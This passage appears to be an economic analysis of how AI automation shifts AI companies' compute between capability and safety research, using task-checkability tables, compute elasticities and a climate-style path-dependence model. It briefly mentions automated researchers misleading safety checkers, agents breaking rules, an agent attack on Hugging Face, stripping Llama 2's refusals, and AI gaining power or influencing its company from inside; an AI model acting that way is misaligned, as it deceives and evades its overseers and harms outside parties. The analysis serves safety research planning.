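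The best evidence on the capability side is METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

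This figure measures how fast the models improve, which is different from how fast researchers finish their tasks. If agents write code ten times faster but experiments take as long as before, models may improve only a little faster. The rate of improvement is the better measure for the two-direction model because it describes the output of the research as a whole.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, AI alone has made capability research about 1.8 times as fast, or between 1.2 and 2.6 times across METR's range. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the pace may be lower for abilities that are hard to score.

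These figures also limit how large a can be. If AI has raised the output of capability research 1.8-fold, a is 1.8 if AI has not helped safety research and 1 if it has helped both equally. So a can be much above 2 at Anthropic only if METR's central estimate is too low or automation has made safety research less productive.

Some capability research is hard to automate as well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that they had not seen. In the published technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved only 15% of its performance gain, despite experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. They fell short because they did not have a good enough idea. Verifying results was not the problem, since a computer could score every attempt.

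Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, much of which has no automatic score. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of ordinary benchmarks. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

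Such weaknesses may not last. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score, 65%, in the October round reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points within about a month. An estimate of *a* that relies on today's models having poor judgment could soon be too high.

### From tasks to a range for a

We can now estimate a from the tasks in each direction.

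1. List the tasks in capability research and in safety research, with the share of working time that each takes without AI. Anthropic's task categories could supply the list. Ho (2026), in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, proposes a similar way to track automation, named after the American database of what people do in each occupation.

2. Rate how checkable each task is. Three grades are enough: a computer can score the result, a person can check it with some effort, or only expert judgment can assess it.

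3. Estimate how much AI speeds up each grade, preferably from trials that compare people with and without AI. Benchmarks can help too. GDPx, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe, has separate tasks for alignment and for AI that improves itself. But a lower score in one field may only mean that its tasks are harder.

4. Work out how long 100 days of work in each direction would take with AI. Dividing the figure for safety by the figure for capability gives a.

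5. Repeat the calculation with other plausible shares and speedups to get a range.

The following numbers are illustrative. The speedups are chosen so that capability research as a whole is about 1.8 times as fast, in line with METR's figures.

| How someone can check the task | Speedup from AI | Capability research, of 100 days | Safety research, of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer scores it | 4 | 40 | 20 |
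| A person checks it with some effort | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Only expert judgment can assess it | 1 | 30 | 50 |

With AI, the capability work takes 10 + 15 + 30 = 55 days, and the safety work takes 5 + 15 + 50 = 70 days, so a is 70/55, or about 1.3. The calculation assumes that each direction needs all of its tasks in fixed proportions, so the slow tasks limit the overall speedup. If researchers can do more of the fast tasks in place of the slow ones, both directions speed up more.

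Suppose AI becomes so fast that the tasks in the first two rows take almost no time. Capability research still needs its 30 days of judgment and safety research its 50, so a rises to about 1.7 and can't go higher. If AI instead gets no faster at those tasks but doubles the speed of judgment, the totals are 40 and 45 days, and a falls to about 1.1. Better models can therefore move a in either direction, depending on which skills improve.

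The value of a also depends on the shares. If 70 of the 100 days of safety research depend on judgment, 20 on checks by people and 10 on computer scores, a is 1.5. A range from 1 to 2, with 1.3 as a starting point, seems reasonable for now. Values below 1 are possible if a shortage of compute holds back capability research more than safety research. Values above 2 would become more likely if automated researchers started to mislead the people who check safety work.

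In the example, AI's speedup varies more within safety research than between safety and capability research. AI speeds up scored safety tasks fourfold and doesn't speed up judgment tasks, while it speeds up capability research as a whole only about 1.3 times as much as safety research. With AI, 100 days of work on a scored task such as jailbreaks would take 25 days, less than half the time needed for 100 days of average capability work.

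The real variation could be just as wide. Even among failures that have benchmarks, the agents in Chen and colleagues' study closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, though these shares depend on each benchmark's difficulty as well as the agents' skill. Africa's estimates range from almost complete automation of well-specified tasks to a twofold speedup for formalization.

The value of a therefore depends on what a company counts as safety research. Suppose it changes its 100 days of safety work to 50 days of scored tasks, 30 days of tasks that people check and 20 days of judgment. With AI, this work takes 47.5 days and a falls to about 0.9, so safety research appears to gain more from automation than capability research does. Yet AI is no better than before at judging whether a model is safe, and the company spends less time on that question.

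Incentives could push companies toward this kind of change. The two-direction model also applies to the choice between scored and unscored safety work, where a is 4 in this example. If λ is 0.5 and payers treat the two as substitutes, with an ε of 2, resources for scored work rise about 2.5-fold relative to unscored work. A company that started with 3% of its research compute on each kind and kept its total safety share at 6% would end up with 4.3% on scored work and 1.7% on unscored work. Payers who understood that they needed both would have an ε below 1, and resources would shift toward unscored work instead. But customers and regulators who see only benchmark scores can't easily tell the two kinds of safety apart.

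## Accounting for compute

The estimate that AI helps capability research about 1.3 times as much as safety research covers only researchers' time. Research also needs compute for experiments. Automation mainly makes labor cheaper, so teams that spend mostly on people save more than teams that spend mostly on compute. Safety teams probably spend relatively more on people, so accounting for compute could bring the relative productivity gain, a, below 1.

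### If research labor became ten times cheaper

Suppose, for example, that labor is 30% of the cost of capability research and 60% of the cost of safety research, and compute is the rest. Suppose also that AI makes labor ten times cheaper while the price of compute stays the same.

The savings depend on the input elasticity, σ, which measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. Researchers who are short of chips can plan their experiments more carefully or try ideas on small models first. If that works well, σ is high. If every idea needs a large experiment however clever the researcher is, σ is close to 0. The formula for the new cost of a unit of research is

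new cost / old cost = [s · w^(1−σ) + (1 − s)]^(1/(1−σ))

where s is labor's share of the cost before the change and w is the new price of labor divided by the old one, here 0.1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes w^s. Capability research then costs 0.1^0.3, or 50%, of what it did before, and safety research costs 0.1^0.6, or 25%. When σ is 0.5, capability research costs (0.3 × 0.316 + 0.7)², or 63%. The table shows how many times cheaper each direction becomes, and the most it could gain if labor were free.

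| σ | Capability research | Safety research | Capability, free labor | Safety, free labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 6.4 | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 6.25 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The limits for a σ of 0.5 assume that the company spends its labor savings on more chips. If it can't get more chips, even unlimited free labor raises capability research output only 1.4-fold and safety research output 2.5-fold.

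σ strongly affects how much cheaper research becomes, but it has less effect on the comparison. After the tenfold fall, the factor for safety is between 1.6 and 2 times the factor for capability in every row. A forecast of the research split can therefore tolerate more uncertainty about σ than a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

Because some work is duplicated, progress rises less than the amount of research does. With λ at 0.5 and σ at 1, the same budget buys twice as much capability research and four times as much safety research, but capability progress rises only 1.4-fold and safety progress 2-fold, so a is about 0.7. In the two-direction model, a 16 to 1 split between capability and safety research would become about 13 to 1 if payers treat the two as substitutes, with an ε of 2. If they treat them as complements, with an ε of 0.5, the split would become about 20 to 1, because the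 company needs less money to keep safety progress in step. In both cases, safety progress speeds up relative to capability progress.

### How much compute each direction uses

Two estimates give some support to the 30% labor share for capability research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that 59% to 75% of research spending at a leading AI company goes to compute, which leaves about a third for labor. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. Since most research at these companies is capability research, its labor share should be close to the overall figure.

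Nobody has published a labor share for safety research, so the 60% is an assumption. It implies that a capability researcher uses 3.5 times as many chips as a safety researcher with the same pay. At a company where safety gets 6% of research compute, as at Anthropic in one week of July, safety teams would then have about 18% of the researchers. A company could easily check this, and if the share is only 6%, safety and capability research use equal amounts of compute per person and safety has no advantage of this kind.

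Many safety projects need very little compute. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, lets outside researchers use a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips. In one project listed on CAIS's *Compute Cluster* page, researchers spent a few hundred dollars to change Meta's Llama 2 model so that it rarely refused harmful requests. In Chen and colleagues' study, all the training methods that agents tried took about 800 chip-hours in total.

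Testing a frontier model before release takes far more compute. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company used the equivalent of about 700,000 A100 chip-hours on automated red teaming, in which AI systems look for ways around a model's safeguards. The CAIS cluster would need almost four months for that, while the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do it in less than half an hour. A test too large for any outside group to run may therefore take only a small share of the company's compute.

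Capability research uses compute mostly for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of released models. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Small experiments can't always replace large ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the algorithms that most improve large models also take the most compute to find and validate.

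### Estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They collected 27 yearly observations across the four companies, covering staff, wages, compute and the price of renting chips. The more companies increase their compute per employee when chips become cheaper relative to wages, the higher σ is.

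Whitfill and Wu first measured compute as the total number of calculations and estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labor and experiments can't replace each other at all.

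The same data can support both results. If chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher, σ is 2 when compute is measured in calculations. But if the company's largest model also takes 100 times as much compute to train, each researcher can still run only the same number of full-size experiments, even though each experiment now costs ten times as much relative to wages. σ is then 0 when compute is measured in experiments.

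We can't tell from the data which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant fraction would give the same estimates, because the method uses only changes in the ratio of compute to labor. But if the true fraction changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, especially the one for full-size experiments. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research.

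Whitfill and Wu checked the results with other samples and assumptions. For total compute, σ fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 would put a limit on what cheap labor can achieve. The estimate for full-size experiments stayed near or below zero in every check.

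Later work hasn't produced a better measurement. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, perhaps with AI agents providing the labor to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

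Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, to describe how easily one research task can replace another. However, the central figure comes from a model of the whole economy, and Tadepalli's own model leaves out compute for experiments. According to the post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, even with a σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

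A reasonable working range for σ seems to be 0.5 to 1. Values near zero are hard to believe for research as a whole, because researchers learn from small experiments. Values far above 1 are hard to justify, because new methods have to work on increasingly large models. σ may also differ between the directions. If it is 0.5 for capability research, which often needs large experiments, and 1 for safety research, which can more often use small models, the tenfold fall in labor cost reduces the cost of capability research by a factor of 1.6 and that of safety research by a factor of 4.

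### How fast labor gets cheaper

Epoch AI's researchers measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, it could fall tenfold in about eleven months. In January 2025, answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

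The price of compute fell only about a sixth as fast as the price of AI labor. If both prices fell exponentially, compute became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, so the price of AI labor fell nearly as much relative to compute as it did in absolute terms.

Research labor probably gets cheaper more slowly than these prices fall. The price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A company running its own model doesn't pay that premium, so it doesn't benefit when the premium disappears. Researchers also tend to move to the newest model instead of saving money with an old one. An agent's work also includes failed attempts that someone has to check.

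For an AI company, the better measure is how much less computing a model needs to do the same task. Tadepalli's central estimate is a 2.5-fold improvement each year, with a range of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. At the central rate, the computing needed falls tenfold in two and a half years. Better chips also help. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, AI hardware's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

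### The internal price of compute

A chip-hour costs a company whatever that hour would have earned in its best alternative use. If the company pays $3 an hour for a chip but could earn $8 by using it to serve customers, the internal price is $8. A safety experiment that takes 10,000 chip-hours has to be worth at least $80,000 plus the cost of labor, though the company would record only $30,000 for the chips in its accounts.

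The two prices would be similar if a company could rent as many chips as it wanted. But OpenAI describes a "compute-constrained world" in which demand for its models grows faster than capacity. Capability research can also raise the internal price. If investors would pay a lot for a lead over rivals, a chip-hour in capability research could be worth $12, and the safety experiment would then have to be worth more than that per chip-hour. A race between companies therefore makes safety research more expensive even if safety teams use the same number of chips.

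Safety projects can still be worth their compute at a high internal price, particularly when they prevent expensive interruptions. According to Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about $770 million a week. An accident that left a tenth of that capacity idle for two weeks would cost a company of that size about $150 million. A project that lowered the chance of such an accident from 20% to 10% would be worth about $15 million, enough to buy almost two million chip-hours at $8 each.

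The internal price also changes from hour to hour. When customers are asleep, some chips may be idle, and the company can run small, interruptible experiments on them at almost no cost. Safety projects that fit on a few chips can use this idle time, but a large training run usually can't because it needs thousands of chips at the same time.

### What reduces safety's advantage

AI workers also run on chips. When people do the research and σ is 1, doubling the internal price of compute raises the cost of capability research by about 62% and the cost of safety research by only 32%. When agents do all the work, the same price increase doubles both costs. Safety research can still gain more than capability research as agents become more efficient, but a chip shortage no longer raises its cost by less.

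OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute that AI uses for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started below 1%. OpenAI hasn't published the current figure. Cunningham and colleagues found no data from any company on how much of its research spending goes to running AI workers.

Replacing people with agents also changes the measured split. Take a company that spends $1 billion on capability research, including $700 million on chips, and $100 million on safety research, including $40 million on chips. The split by compute is 17.5 to 1. If agents replace all the people and the budgets stay the same, all the money goes to chips and the split becomes 10 to 1, although the company hasn't changed its priorities.

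Safety research may also need more compute per project as models improve. CAIS notes that useful safety research often requires cutting-edge models, which are expensive to run. Some failures may appear only in very capable models, and an agent that works for a day can take a day to test. If labor's share of safety costs falls from 60% to 40% and σ is 1, a tenfold fall in labor cost reduces the cost of safety research by a factor of only 2.5, compared with 2.0 for capability research. Outside researchers would have the most trouble. CAIS's *New Project Approval Form* describes a scheduling system that gives lower priority to jobs that need many chips.

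Labor that AI can't do stays expensive, and safety research probably needs more of it. In the illustration based on task types, expert judgment took up 30% of the time in capability research and 50% in safety research. If AI makes all other labor ten times cheaper and each project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, labor as a whole becomes 2.7 times cheaper for capability and 1.8 times cheaper for safety. With σ at 1, the total cost of research then falls by a factor of 1.35 for capability and 1.43 for safety, so safety loses most of its advantage.

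In Tadepalli's model, researchers can partly make up for scarce judgment by doing more of the automated tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, unlimited AI labor could increase the output of a fixed number of people almost sixfold when half the tasks still need a person, and about 22-fold when 30% do. Each task that still needs a person therefore limits safety research, even if AI labor becomes practically free.

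Finally, AI can reduce the compute that experiments need. OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 to optimize training systems, and Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, cut the training time of language models by 1%. Capability research benefits more from these savings because it uses more compute. Suppose labor becomes ten times cheaper and each experiment needs half as much compute. If σ is 1, capability research becomes 3.2 times cheaper and safety research 5.3 times cheaper. Safety research then gains 1.6 times as much as capability research, compared with twice as much if experiments needed the same compute as before.

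With λ at 0.5, this would make capability research about 1.8 times as fast, which happens to match the speedup from AI that METR's figures imply for Anthropic. That speedup is hard to explain by cheaper labor alone, because with σ at 0.5, even free labor would make capability research only 1.4 times as fast. So either AI is already saving compute as well as labor, σ is higher than 0.5, or labor is more than 30% of the cost.

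Accounting for compute lowers the starting estimate of a from 1.3 to about 1, because safety's greater use of labor roughly offsets its greater need for judgment. A plausible range is 0.7 to 1.6. The low end applies if all research labor becomes ten times cheaper in both directions and nothing else changes. The high end applies if only capability labor becomes cheaper and AI halves the compute that experiments need in both directions.

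## Testing whether an early lead grows or corrects itself

The estimates of demand, automation and compute describe the research split at one point in time. But researchers build on earlier results, so a company that puts sixteen times as much compute into capability research as into safety research this year also changes what each direction can achieve next year. *Path dependence* is the tendency of a leading technology to attract more research because it offers more to build on. If AI research is path-dependent, capability could keep extending its lead even if payers' demand stayed the same and automation helped both directions equally.

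### Clean and dirty technology

The main model of path dependence in directed technical change comes from climate economics. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) describes an economy that uses a clean input, such as solar power, and a dirty one, such as coal power. In each period, scientists choose which of the two to improve. A successful scientist improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage and receives the profits from it for one period. The next scientist starts from the improved machine.

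Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, write the relative profit from research in a form close to the earlier formula for graduates and other workers:

profit_clean / profit_dirty = (η_clean / η_dirty) · (p_clean / p_dirty)^(1/β) · (L_clean / L_dirty) · (Q_clean / Q_dirty)

Here η is a scientist's chance of success, p is the price of the input, L is the number of workers who produce it, and β is again the share of revenue that goes to wages. The price and market size effects are the same as before. The new term is Q, the quality of the machines that scientists have already developed. If coal machines are twice as good as solar machines, this term alone halves the relative profit from solar research.

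Quality also affects prices and the number of workers. Better coal machines make coal power cheaper, which lowers the profit from improving them further. But workers can now move between the two sectors, and if the inputs are substitutes they move to the more advanced one. After combining these effects, relative profit is proportional to

(Q_clean / Q_dirty)^((ε−1)·β)

The exponent is positive if ε is above 1 and negative if below. Suppose β is two-thirds, clean machines are half as good as dirty ones, and scientists are equally likely to succeed with either. Clean research earns about 60% less than dirty research if ε is 3, but 26% more if ε is 0.5.

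With substitutes, buyers choose the cheaper source of power. Coal is cheaper, so it has the larger market, scientists improve coal machines, and coal gets cheaper still. In the model, all scientists work on dirty technology forever unless someone intervenes. With complements, neglecting one input makes it a bottleneck. A factory can't replace electricity with more workers. If its workers become more productive while its machines use as much power as before, energy becomes a larger share of its costs, and inventors work on saving it. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite a study of the American economy in which energy-saving technology took off with the oil shocks of the 1970s. They also report evidence of path dependence from car makers' patents.

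Because of lock-in, a temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect. A government can pay scientists to work on clean technology until it is far enough ahead to be the more profitable choice without the subsidy. With β at two-thirds, a temporary subsidy is enough to stop the growth of dirty production if ε is at least 1.5. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, research still switches, but a growing economy keeps using more of the dirty input, so regulation has to be permanent. The estimates of ε that Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite for clean and dirty energy are mostly 2 or more. With complements, scientists return to the old balance of research when the subsidy ends.

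Delay is harmful because scientists keep improving dirty technology in the meantime. The subsidy then has to last longer, and the economy grows slowly while clean technology catches up. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that if people discount the future at 0.1% a year, waiting ten years could be as harmful as an 8.5% cut in consumption when ε is 10, or a 2.3% cut when ε is 3. At a discount rate of 1.5%, these figures fall to 0.7% and 0.04%, so the case against waiting depends heavily on how much weight people give to the distant future.

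### Where AI safety differs from clean energy

To apply the climate model to AI, we can replace dirty technology with capability, clean technology with safety, and the quality of machines with what researchers in each direction already know. In AI, as in the climate model, new research builds on past knowledge. A team that trains a new AI model starts from the code and methods behind the last one, and a team that builds a lie detector starts from earlier work on interpretability. But scientists in the climate model lose their profits after one period, so they ignore what their work is worth later. An AI company can keep a method secret and build on it for years, which gives it more reason to plan ahead, unless it expects the race to be over by then.

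Substitution is harder to carry over from energy to AI. Solar power does the same job as coal power, and a country could in principle run on solar power alone. Safety and capability are parts of the same product, and nobody would buy a perfectly safe model that couldn't do anything. Payers may accept a little less safety in exchange for a little more capability, as an ε above 1 implies, but they will not give up all capability for safety.

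Complements are the better case for AI, because they pull research toward safety when safety falls behind, but they are the worst case in the climate model. There, the economy can't grow without using more of the dirty input, so the only way to avoid a disaster is to stop growth.

Two variants of the climate model resemble AI research more closely. In one, Acemoglu and colleagues let scientists reduce the pollution from existing machines instead of developing clean replacements. A subsidy can still prevent a disaster, but only if it is permanent. In the other, Dechezleprêtre and Hémous add "grey innovation", such as a more efficient petrol engine. Inventors keep fuel-saving and other improvements in balance without a subsidy, because the two are complements. Emissions still grow, and reducing them through grey innovation takes a permanent subsidy and slows the economy. Similarly, customers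 may pay for enough safety research to make a model useful to them, while the danger to everyone else keeps growing.

The original model fits better when two designs for AI compete. A system that is safe from the start, for example because its developers can prove how it will behave, would have to compete with language models that have had years of research. Most new training methods and chips suit language models, so the alternative falls further behind even if it is a better idea. A temporary subsidy could work here if the safer design can eventually do the same jobs. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the example of early Internet protocols, which engineers designed with little thought for security and which are still expensive to protect. It also cites an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development.

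### A three-period example

The two-direction model can include path dependence if each direction's productivity is proportional to its accumulated knowledge. The *lead*, defined as capability's knowledge divided by safety's, then replaces a in the formula for the research split r.

Suppose λ is 0.5, relative demand κ is 1, and capability starts with a lead of 2. The company does the same total amount of research in every period, enough to double knowledge in one direction if all of it went there. With an ε of 2, the formula gives an r of 1.59, so safety gets 39% of research. Safety knowledge grows by the square root of 0.39, or 62%, and capability knowledge by 78%. The lead is then 2.20, which determines r for the next period. These illustrative results show the lead at the end of each period.

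| Period | Safety's share, ε = 2 | Lead, ε = 2 | Safety's share, ε = 0.5 | Lead, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 2.20 | 61% | 1.82 |
| 2 | 37% | 2.45 | 60% | 1.68 |
| 3 | 35% | 2.77 | 59% | 1.56 |

The lead grows and safety's share of research shrinks when ε is 2, but when ε is 0.5 the lead corrects itself and safety needs a slightly smaller share each period. Lock-in is more gradual than in the climate model because the first few safety researchers duplicate little of each other's work and are always worth paying for. The example assumes that payers consider only progress made in the current period. If they considered the whole gap between capability and safety, both lock-in and correction would be faster.

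Correction takes much longer from a split of 16 to 1, which was Anthropic's in one week of July. As calculated earlier, a κ of 8 with an ε of 2, or a κ of 64 with an ε of 0.5, would explain that split. If the lead is 1 today and ε is 2, safety's share falls from 5.9% in the first period to 4.4% in the second and 3.2% in the third, and the lead reaches 4.4. If ε is 0.5, the share rises to 7.8% and then 10.1%, but the lead still reaches 3.6. The lead stops growing only when safety gets half of all research, so safety could fall far behind at a company on a self-correcting path before the correction happens.

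With the same numbers, a temporary subsidy would probably not be enough for safety. If ε is 2 and κ is 8, research would stay on safety after the subsidy ended only if safety knowledge had first grown 64-fold while capability knowledge did not grow. That would take six periods with no capability research, and each period of delay would add about two-thirds of a period. By then, payers would also have to want still more safety instead of any new capability, which is hard to believe. Support for safety research would probably have to be permanent, as it is for grey innovation.

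### Spillovers between the two directions

In the example, each direction learns only from its own past. Acemoglu uses a number, δ, to describe how true this is. In the two-direction model, *a* becomes the lead raised to the power δ. If δ is 1, nothing learned in one direction helps the other. If δ is 0, both draw equally on all knowledge, and a lead gives no advantage in research.

In Acemoglu's version, with a fixed number of workers of each kind, a lead grows if the derived elasticity d is above 1/δ. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous let workers move between sectors, and the threshold becomes 2 − δ. If δ is 0.5, the thresholds are 2 and 1.5. In the two-direction model the threshold for ε also depends on λ:

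ε > λ / (λ + δ − 1)

With λ at 0.5 and δ at 1, the lead grows if ε is above 1. If δ is 0.75, ε has to be above 2, the top of the plausible range. If δ is 0.5 or less, the lead eventually stops growing for any value of ε, though the lead may be very large by then. δ would be 0.75 if 1% more safety knowledge made safety research 0.75% more productive, 1% more capability knowledge made it 0.25% more productive, and capability research benefited only from capability knowledge. Fairly modest spillovers could therefore prevent lock-in, but Acemoglu notes that δ is hard to measure.

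Hendrycks and Mazeika give several examples of capability work that helps safety. Pre-training makes models more accurate and less easily confused by unusual inputs. A model that better predicts the effects of its actions is more capable and may cause fewer accidents. Better models also do better research, but this narrows the gap between capabilities and safety only if safety research benefits more than capability research.

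Safety work can raise capability too, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call "capabilities externalities". Training on human feedback is one example, and work on truthfulness is another if it mainly makes a model more accurate. In the formula, this spillover also lowers δ, because capability research then depends partly on safety research. But it also speeds up capability progress, and a company may favor the safety projects that do this most. Safety's share of compute could then rise without making models much safer.

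Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers measure how each method affects capability as well as safety. They tested this on anomaly detection, in which a model recognizes inputs unlike those it learned from. More accurate image models were generally better at it, but some methods improved detection without improving accuracy much. Some researchers object that they have to advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can use the capabilities others develop. The reply is convincing if safety researchers get access to the newest models soon enough to study them before release.

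### How the cost of safety changes

Whether a growing lead is dangerous depends on how much safety a given level of capability requires. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, calls this requirement a "safety tax", which varies with capability. The total investment in safety levels off if researchers solve a problem once and for all, but keeps rising if every more capable model brings new problems. The tax can also peak, staying high until researchers find ways to be safe with less investment.

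Unlike most technologies, AI can help people manage the dangers it creates. It can do safety research, and it might also help companies and governments agree on limits. Cotton-Barratt (2024) therefore argues in *AI safety tax dynamics* that the safety tax depends on which kinds of work AI automates first. The tax rises if capability research comes first and falls if safety research does.

Cotton-Barratt expects the risk of existential catastrophe to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as smart as people would find it hard to cause such a catastrophe, because they would need an independent power base or enough compute to run a leading laboratory in secret. They could try to influence a company from inside, but the company would be looking for that. In the middle period, AI may be far better than people at only some kinds of research, and its advantage is probably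 greater in capability research than in safety research because capability results are easier to measure. Very advanced systems would be good at both, and by then researchers would know much more about how to build safe ones.

The last step is the least certain. It assumes that AI will become good at questions whose answers nobody can test, or at designing measures for them. Training on checkable tasks may not produce either ability. Cotton-Barratt is not very confident about the timing either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which showed that current systems can cause harm outside a company, but Cotton-Barratt's claim about early systems concerns only existential catastrophes.

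If there is such a peak, self-correction may come too late. In the complements example, payers respond to a gap that already exists, and safety's share takes three periods to rise from 6% to 10%. If AI research speeds up so much that the middle period lasts only a few months, companies would need safety's share to be high before that period begins.

Cheaper compute could make this harder. In the model from *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a fall in the price of compute makes identical competitors safer only if safety has higher returns to scale than performance. That is, increasing spending on both by the same proportion must raise safety relative to performance. Gan's starting values imply the reverse, because capability research gains more from extra compute than safety learning does.

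Even a breakthrough in safety could weaken later efforts. In *Mirage on the Horizon*, Acemoglu and Rafey (2018) study geoengineering (cooling the planet directly or removing carbon from the air). If a government can't commit to future carbon taxes, a geoengineering breakthrough can harm the environment, because firms expect lower taxes and do less clean research. Similarly, if a lie detector works on today's AI models, companies could expect looser rules and might stop funding research on models that could deceive it.

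### Telling the two cases apart

Safety's share of research compute after an incident can help show whether capability's early lead will correct itself. An incident shows payers how far safety has fallen behind. If they treat capability and safety as complements, safety's share should rise and stay higher until the gap narrows. If the share instead jumps from, say, 6% to 9% and is back at 6% six months later, while agents break their rules as often as before, then payers responded to the news rather than the gap, and the lead may keep growing. Incidents that lead to new laws are weaker evidence, because a law can raise the share at any ε.

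The comparison has to use shares, since a company whose compute grows fourfold a year will probably spend more on safety after an incident whatever its priorities. Anthropic measured its 6% in the same month as the Hugging Face attack. If it repeated the measurement with the same definitions, outsiders could see whether its share had changed. There is no comparable starting figure for OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack.

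Extra money after an incident also achieves more if it can build on earlier work. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to have safety methods ready before a crisis, because people in a crisis will use whatever ideas are available. In the three-period example, a company with half as much safety knowledge makes half as much safety progress with the same emergency budget.

That advantage disappears if safety results don't carry over from older models to newer ones. The evidence so far is mixed. The methods from Chen and colleagues' study also worked on larger models, but the idea that Wen and colleagues tried in Anthropic's production training made no clear difference. Neither test followed a method through several generations of models. A company could run such a test by applying the same methods to each new model. If a method reduced deception by 60% on the old model and by 45% on the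 new one, three-quarters of its effect would have carried over.

Capability results probably stay useful longer than safety results, because companies choose methods that still help in larger models. If half of safety knowledge became useless each period, the lead in the table would grow from 2 to 3.6 over three periods, even with an ε of 0.5. Safety's share of research would meanwhile rise from 61% to 68%, so a forecaster who looked only at the share would think the lead was correcting itself.

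## Combining the estimates into a forecast without new policy

The estimates so far put the relative productivity gain, a, at about 1, with a range from 0.7 to 1.6, and the elasticity of substitution, ε, between 0.5 and 2. The illustrative calculation below combines them. It starts from the 6% of research compute that Anthropic put into safety in one week of July and counts the rest as capability research, so the research split, r, is 94/6, or about 15.7. It sets λ to 0.5 and holds relative demand, κ, fixed, which assumes no new law, coordinated slowdown or accident that changes what payers want.

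Under these assumptions, the model's formula for r reduces to the starting split multiplied by a power of a:

r = 15.7 · a^(2/3) if ε is 2

r = 15.7 · a^(−2/3) if ε is 0.5

Safety's share is 1 / (1 + r). For example, if a and ε are both 2, r is 15.7 × 1.59 = 24.9, and safety's share is 1/25.9, or 3.9%. Relative progress is again proportional to a · r^λ.

| a | ε | Safety's share of research compute | Capability progress relative to safety progress (start = 1) |
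|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 6.0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.9% | 2.52 |
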